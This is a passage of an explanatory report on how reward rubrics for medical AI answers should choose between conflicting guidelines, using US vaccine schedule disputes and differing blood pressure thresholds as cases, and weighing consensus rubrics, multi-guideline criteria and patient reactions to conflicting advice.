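President Trump responded to the dispute with two executive orders. The May order directed the CDC to review its childhood vaccine schedule. The August order recommended vaccines against 11 diseases for every child, down from 18 by the count in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Delivers Gold Standard Childhood Vaccine Recommendations for Americans* (2026). It listed other vaccines for high-risk children or for parents to discuss with a doctor. Groom Law Group's *White House issues executive order on childhood vaccine recommendations*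 explains that the August order did not immediately change what insurers must cover.

On 6 October, an appeals court heard the government's appeal against the block on Kennedy's vaccine panel appointments. The government argued that the block was preventing the committee from meeting (Raymond, 2026, *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy's vaccine panel appointments*). One judge said he could not tell what authority the block rested on, according to Law360's *1st Circ. Sees Gaps In Order Halting RFK's Vaccine Advisers*. The court appears not to have ruled by early December 2026.

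Suppose an American mother asks whether her healthy four-year-old needs a flu vaccine. Four documents could supply the criterion:

| Document | Status in late 2026 | Flu vaccine for a healthy four-year-old |
|---|---|---|
| Federal schedule from before June 2025 | In force because of the March ruling | Every year |
| CDC schedule of January 2026 | Suspended by the court | Parents and doctor decide |
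| Executive order of August 2026 | Policy, with no immediate change to coverage | Not for every child |
| AAP schedule of 2026 | Professional advice that at least 23 states and Washington, DC, say they will follow | Every year |

A rubric that followed only the CDC would have rewarded the answer "every year" until January, "discuss it with your doctor" from then until March, and "every year" again since, although nothing about flu changed in those months. Following a single body keeps criteria consistent only while that body's guidance stays the same, so a criterion needs to record the guideline's version and legal status as well as the body's name.

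The local rule works better now, because the federal schedule in force and the AAP's both recommend the vaccine. If the CDC readopts the January schedule through the proper procedures, the two schedules will differ, and "the patient's jurisdiction" could mean the country or the state. American states set their own vaccine requirements for schools. A federal judge in California has also allowed a group of states to challenge the reduced recommendations, partly because they could cost state health programmes money, according to Law360's *State Coalition Can Pursue Challenge To HHS Vax Overhaul*. If the schedules do differ, a mother in a state that follows the AAP would have a good claim to the AAP's answer.

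Evidence can settle part of the dispute. Fierce Pharma's *Trump signs executive order to overhaul pediatric vaccine recommendations* quotes Andrew Racine, the AAP's president, who points to dozens of studies, covering millions of people, that found no link between vaccines and autism. A rubric criterion that rejects such a link should not change with the CDC's leadership.

The government's main comparison, however, is with the number of vaccines other rich countries recommend, which does not show what would happen to American children if they had fewer. *Trump Attempts To EO America Into Mimicking Denmark's Vaccination Schedules* (Geigner, 2026), which is hostile to the policy, reports a Danish official's objection that Denmark has free universal healthcare and fewer serious outcomes from the diseases it doesn't vaccinate against. If so, each country's schedule could be right for its own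 children.

Whether patients can get the recommended vaccine also matters. The August order favours separate vaccines for measles, mumps and rubella, but none is available in the United States, as Southwick (2026) notes in *Medical groups reject Trump's order on childhood vaccines*. A criterion that rewarded recommending separate injections would reward advice that no parent there can follow. An outcome-based reward would not help for years, because it could not be calculated until children fell ill.

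### Who is entitled to decide?

The court's March ruling was about legitimacy. The court found that officials had skipped required steps, which would have been unlawful even if the new schedule had been medically ideal. Trust for America's Health's *Statement in Response to Executive Order on Childhood Vaccine Recommendations* (2026) makes a similar complaint, that the order bypasses independent expert review. O'Leary's warning, by contrast, is about accuracy, because he thinks parents will get bad advice.

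An elected government has a mandate to decide how much weight parental choice should have, but winning an election does not give it the expertise to say what a vaccine does. The AAP has that expertise, but it is a private society with no such mandate. A developer who always follows the government gives whoever holds office some control over what a chatbot tells millions of parents, while always following the AAP lets a private company and a private society overrule public policy.

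The best argument for following the local guideline on questions of value is that it has legitimacy. NICE's limit on what a year of healthy life may cost applies to people whose taxes pay for the health service and who can vote for a government that would change the limit. An AI company in California has no comparable standing to set that limit for patients in Leeds, or to apply NICE's limit to patients in Ohio.

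A national body deserves deference on questions of fact only because it is likely to be right, so strong evidence should be able to override it. A developer could therefore choose a rule for each criterion instead of one for the whole rubric. In a rubric for the 42-year-old in Leeds, the starting age would come from the British programme, the frequency of false alarms from the best available studies, and any statement about who pays from English rules.

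Someone would still have to sort the criteria, and people might disagree about how. "Every child should have a yearly flu vaccine" combines a prediction about how many children will fall ill with a view about how far the state should press parents to vaccinate. A developer could split this into two criteria, one for an accurate account of the vaccine's benefits and risks and one for the recommendation in force where the child lives. If the CDC lawfully adopted the January schedule, only the second criterion would need to change.

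## Can a reward avoid choosing between guidelines?

Choosing a guideline for each criterion takes a lot of work, and people will object to many of the choices, so a developer might prefer to avoid choosing. The rubric could reward only the advice that all the guidelines share, accept any answer that follows a recognised guideline, or reward an accurate account of how the guidelines differ.

To compare these options, suppose the 45-year-old woman whose readings average 134/84 says that she lives in Leeds. She asks whether she has high blood pressure and whether she will need tablets. Two sample answers both tell her to eat less salt, exercise more and keep checking her blood pressure, but they respond differently to her questions:

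- Answer A: "Yes, you have stage 1 hypertension. If your blood pressure is still this high in six months, you should start tablets."
- Answer B: "No, hypertension starts at 140/90, and you don't need tablets at this level."

Each rubric below gives 3 points for the advice on salt and exercise and 2 points for the advice to keep checking. The table lists the remaining criteria, with invented points, and the two scores.

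| Rubric | Other positive criteria | Loses 4 points | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American guideline | Says she has stage 1 hypertension (+3) and should start tablets if lifestyle change fails (+2) | Says she does not have hypertension | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| NICE | Says she is below the threshold for hypertension (+3) and does not need tablets (+2) | Says she has hypertension | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Shared advice only | None | None | 1.0 | 1.0 |
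| Any recognised guideline | Classifies her reading as a recognised guideline does (+3) and gives the same guideline's advice on tablets (+2) | Gives a diagnosis that no recognised guideline supports | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Account of the disagreement | Says that in England she does not have hypertension or need tablets (+3), that American advice differs (+1), and why (+1) | Presents another country's advice as the advice for her | 0.1 | 0.8 |

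### Rewarding only shared advice

The shared-advice rubric gives both answers full marks, so it doesn't wrongly penalize either. But a reply that mentioned only salt, exercise and rechecking would also get full marks, even though it answers neither of her questions. That might do little harm at first, but six months later she still wouldn't know whether to take a daily tablet.

A shared-advice rubric would have the same gap on many other questions. The eight blood-pressure guidelines that Alper and colleagues compared differed in direction on about four in ten questions, and the rubric would have no criterion on the main point of any of those. For the 42-year-old who asks about a mammogram, it would reward a warning about false alarms but not a recommendation on whether to have the test.

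The closest published method looks for agreement between models, not between guidelines. Zhu and colleagues build each ConRub-Med rubric in four steps:

1. GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each write 20 to 30 criteria from the question and, where there is one, a reference answer.
2. A fourth model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, removes criteria that contain medical errors or conflict with the reference answer, and groups those that make the same point.
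3. A group survives only if all three models contributed to it. The fourth model then turns it into one clear criterion.
4. The rubric keeps at most ten of these criteria and adds two general ones, on factual correctness and appropriateness.

To test the method, the researchers trained copies of a small model on the same 5,166 questions with different rubrics. The original model scored 6.3 on HealthBench-Hard. Training on rubrics from any one of the three models raised the score to between 23.6 and 26.0, while training on the agreed rubrics raised it to 32.7. Also changing the scoring and the handling of tied rewards brought it to 39.0. The researchers trained each version only once. Training on the agreed rubrics also made the model much worse at following instructions. Its score on one test fell from 87 to 45, though the change to tied rewards recovered much of that loss.

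Two medical experts then judged criteria for 17 questions without knowing the source of each criterion. Both considered 99% of the agreed criteria clinically relevant, compared with 86–87% of those from a single model. But they considered at least 98% of the criteria in both groups medically valid. The agreement rule seems to have removed mainly unimportant criteria, so the comparison gives little evidence about whether the rule would remove wrong ones.

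Requiring three models to agree on a criterion can't reduce the lead of the one they write more often, so it would probably not remove an American assumption that the models share. Suppose each model writes the American criterion for 90% of disputed questions, about as often as three other models gave American answers in Bazerbachi and colleagues' radiology cases. If the models choose independently, all three write the American criterion for 73% of questions (0.9³) and the other country's for 0.1% (0.1³), so the American share of the surviving criteria rises to 99.9%. If the models always choose alike, the share stays at 90%.

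The models aren't fully independent either, because they are all given the same reference answer. If that answer follows American advice, all three are likely to copy it, and the fourth model may delete a British criterion because it conflicts with the answer. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the three models may make the same error, and that their rule can discard a useful criterion that only one or two of them produced.

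ConRub-Med's scoring would make such an error more harmful. An answer gets +1 for a criterion it meets, 0 if it omits the point and −1 if it gets the point wrong. The penalty makes sense for a wrong dose, but if "states that 134/84 is stage 1 hypertension" passed the agreement rule, answer B would get −1, while an answer that avoided the subject would get 0.

A guideline can also affect the reward when no disputed criterion remains. The general criterion on factual correctness leaves the grader to decide whether "hypertension starts at 140/90" is true. When all eight sampled answers receive identical rewards, a judging model compares them in pairs and can prefer one because the other contains a clear medical error. A judge that relied only on the American threshold might prefer answer A. This would not happen often, since the judge gave a consistent preference in only 120 of 3,388 comparisons.

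### Accepting any recognised guideline

A criterion that accepts several guidelines should list them, or the grader will decide which ones count. For this patient it might read: "Describes 134/84 as stage 1 hypertension (ACC/AHA 2025), elevated (ESC 2024, JSH 2025) or below the threshold for hypertension (NICE, WHO)."

A second criterion would require the advice on tablets to come from the same guideline. Otherwise a model could tell her that she has stage 1 hypertension but needs no tablets below 160/100, which combines two guidelines into a plan that neither panel recommends.

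Published examples of such criteria are hard to find, but the criteria would make some tests fairer. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, some criteria required answers to name a supporting source, usually a Chinese guideline, although the questions did not ask for one. The researchers acknowledge that answers relying on equivalent international guidance may have lost points. A list of acceptable guidelines would keep such answers from being wrongly marked down.

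The rule is too permissive for a patient who wants advice. Answer A scores 1.0 even though the woman lives in Leeds and the answer never mentions that its advice is American. She may worry about a diagnosis that her doctor would not make, or ask for tablets that her doctor would not prescribe.

Training on this rubric would not correct the problem, because answers A and B earn the same reward. If a model gave American advice to 90% of British patients before training, the reward would do nothing to lower that share.

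A developer could add a criterion that rewards naming the guideline and its country. The woman would then know that answer A is American advice, but she would still have to find out what NICE recommends.

The developer also has to decide which guidelines belong on the list. If the list included both the American Academy of Pediatrics' vaccine schedule and the CDC's suspended one, the answers "every year" and "discuss it with your doctor" would both earn full marks on the question about a four-year-old's flu vaccine. Accepting several guidelines works best when the patient would do about equally well under any of them.

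### Rewarding an accurate account

Under the last rubric in the table, answer B scores 0.8 because it gives the advice that applies in England but doesn't mention the disagreement. An answer could earn all ten points by replacing B's reply to her questions with this:

> In England this does not count as high blood pressure, and your doctor would not normally offer you tablets for it. American doctors would call it stage 1 hypertension and recommend tablets if it stayed this high for three to six months. They expect a small benefit even for people at low risk, but most of the trials were in people at higher risk than you.

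This rubric does choose a guideline, since three of its points depend on NICE's advice being right for a woman in Leeds. But the patient can see the choice and learn about the alternative. If she hadn't said where she lives, the criterion would have to reward explaining which advice applies in which country, or asking where she lives. With a penalty for presenting one country's advice as the only advice, answers A and B would both score 0.1.

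Chen's ARCagent, the question-answering system for ME/CFS, shows how a program can prompt a model to give this kind of account. It does not train the model. Instead it uses a register of four disagreements between sources, over graded exercise, CBT, the criteria for diagnosis and the name of the illness. It handles a question as follows:

1. The program checks the question for phrases that signal one of the four disagreements, including everyday wording such as "can I exercise with ME/CFS".
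2. It retrieves passages from a collection of ten sources and looks up each source's position in the register.
3. If the positions differ, it instructs the model to report both and name their sources. If they agree, it tells the model so.
4. If the question does not involve a registered disagreement, it ranks passages about those disagreements lower, so that the model is less likely to bring them up needlessly.

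Chen tested the system on 1,200 questions in eight categories, including one on conflicts between guidelines. Scores are the percentage of expected points that the answers covered.

| System | Conflict questions | All questions |
|---|---|---|
| ARCagent | 92.5 | 95.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90.4 | 89.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 89.4 | 90.2 |
| Grok-4.20, the model inside ARCagent | 87.6 | 91.1 |
| ARCagent with simpler retrieval | 86.2 | 89.3 |

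On conflict questions, ARCagent scored 4.9 points higher than Grok alone but only 2.1 higher than the best plain model. The version with simpler retrieval scored slightly lower than Grok without any documents, so supplying the guidelines did not by itself improve the score.

There is good reason to doubt that the advantage would carry over to other diseases. Chen, the paper's only author, built the register, the test questions and the lists of expected points, so the test may favour the disagreements the register covers. A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, graded the answers. When three medical graduate students rated a sample of 50 question–answer pairs, plain Grok scored slightly higher overall, 94.1 against 93.6.

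Chen's main example also shows how an account of a conflict between guidelines can be wrong. The question is whether doctors still recommend graded exercise. ARCagent answered that NICE advises against it but IQWiG reports a low-certainty short-term benefit from "structured activity" in some patients. It did not mention that IQWiG reached no verdict on graded exercise, which made the two bodies sound more opposed than they are. Chen also writes that plain Grok failed to mention NICE's position, but the printed answer clearly includes it. A criterion that only rewarded reporting the conflict would have favoured ARCagent's answer, even though it was the more misleading of the two.

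In a better example, a patient has had symptoms for five months without cognitive problems. ARCagent explains that only some diagnostic criteria require cognitive problems, and that one set requires six months of symptoms. It then recommends reassessing her at six months, so the doctor knows what to do next despite the disagreement.

To use this method across medicine, somebody would have to write a register for every disputed topic. A model could suggest entries, the way Bergamaschi and colleagues' system finds regional differences for its test cases, but doctors would still need to check what each guideline body recommends.

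### How do patients respond to conflicting advice?

The sample account is 63 words, compared with 13 for answer B, and it covers only two of the five guidelines. Rubrics can encourage even longer answers because each addition is another chance to earn points. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, researchers asked two models for concise, ordinary and detailed answers. Scores rose by about 0.058, on a scale from 0 to 1, for every extra 1,000 characters. A rubric for this woman should therefore reward only the comparison that could affect her decision, rather than a summary of all five guidelines.

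Conflicting advice can also reduce trust. *Understanding responses to different types of conflicting information about cancer prevention* (2022) randomly assigned 1,027 American adults to read messages about red meat and cancer. Some read that two experts disagreed, some that both experts considered the evidence mixed, and some that one expert had changed position. A control group read a message with no conflict.

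All three kinds of conflict made people think that scientists agreed less about red meat, and the first two also lowered trust in scientists. People who first read advice to limit red meat planned to eat it more often than the control group did, while those who first read that there was no need to limit it planned to eat it less often.

In another experiment, with 3,920 people, conflicting messages made participants less inclined to share or look for health information (Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, *Conflicting messages lower people's desire to share and seek health information*). Some researchers also worry that confusion spreads to undisputed advice, so that hearing about a dispute over tablets might make someone less willing to cut down on salt. Observational studies support that idea, but *Cascade of confusion* (Jesch, 2023) reports that the effect does not hold consistently.

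Many patients find the disagreement between guidelines anyway, so leaving it out would not protect them from it. The review *Conflicting health information* reports that about 50–75% of patients perceive conflicting information about cancer screening guidelines. *Multiple Information Sources and Consequences of Conflicting Information About Medicine Use* surveyed women in several countries about medicines in pregnancy. Among those who used two sources, 17% found conflicting information, compared with 28% of those who used four or more.

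Admitting uncertainty may soften the effect of a later contradiction. In *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, about 330 people read an announcement about a COVID-19 vaccine that either sounded certain or admitted uncertainty. The two groups were equally willing to have the vaccine at first. After both read conflicting information, willingness fell further among those who had read the certain version, though the final difference between the groups was small. A woman in Leeds who gets only answer B might react similarly when she finds the American threshold online.

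The effect of admitting uncertainty also depends on people's existing views. Mendoza and D'Agostino McGowan (2022), in *Quantifying the impact of disclosing uncertainty on adherence to hypothetical health recommendations*, randomly assigned 596 people to see an early public health statement with or without an admission of uncertainty, then gave them advice that differed from it. The admission made people who had been less inclined to agree with the new advice more likely to accept it (odds ratio 1.61). It may have made those already inclined to agree less likely to accept it (odds ratio 0.54), though that result was barely consistent with no effect.

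Some patients will remember only part of an answer that describes conflicting advice. In *Awareness of and reactions to mammography controversy among immigrant women*, researchers told focus groups that experts disagree about when to start mammograms. Many of the women still found the message about starting at 40 highly memorable, and one said, "Because I'm almost 40, it's time to get checked". An answer that gives both starting ages could therefore leave a woman in Leeds remembering the American one. Starting with the advice that applies to her might help.

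Others will decide based on whom they trust. In an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey, 35% of Americans said they would be more likely to accept the American Medical Association's advice on vaccine safety if it conflicted with the CDC's, while 16% said they would be more likely to accept the CDC's.

None of these experiments appears to have tested an answer that explains a disagreement and then tells patients which advice applies to them. Most left people to resolve the conflict themselves, so they may overstate the confusion that a good answer would cause. A trial could test this by giving patients either answer B or the fuller answer, then asking them a week later what they remember and plan to do.

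### When one side is out of date

Reporting two guidelines as equals can mislead a patient if one is out of date. *Neuro-Symbolic Resolution of Recommendation Conflicts in Multimorbidity Clinical Guidelines* (2026), which uses 12 Chinese guidelines, gives the example of SGLT2 inhibitors, diabetes drugs that also protect the heart and kidneys. Older guidelines often rule them out when the eGFR, a standard measure of kidney function, is below 30. Newer ones lower the limit to 20 or 25, or drop it for some uses.

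Suppose a patient's eGFR is 27. Telling them "Guidelines disagree about whether you can take this drug" would be literally true, but it would make an abandoned limit sound current and might put them off a useful treatment. The register therefore needs the date of each recommendation, and the rubric should penalise an answer that presents an outdated one as current.

A newer document isn't always better, however. The CDC used to state on its website that vaccines do not cause autism, but since 2025 it has stated that studies have not ruled out a link. In *CDC communication undermines trust in vaccines* (2026), Robert Böhm and colleagues showed 2,989 American adults the old text, the new text or neither. CIDRAP's *Words matter* reports that those who read the new text thought vaccines were riskier, were less inclined to get recommended vaccinations and trusted the CDC less, whatever their politics.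 Rewarding a model for presenting both versions as reasonable could have a similar effect on parents.

The guidelines reasonably disagree about blood pressure, but four of the five bodies would not diagnose hypertension at 134/84, so saying only that "guidelines disagree" wrongly suggests an even split. Counting bodies is still a poor substitute for weighing evidence, because several panels may rely on the same trials. It would be more useful to reward an estimate of what the tablets would do, which the patient could discuss with a doctor in Leeds or in Ohio. One such estimate is that they would prevent about two cardiovascular events for every 1,000 low-risk people treated for ten years.
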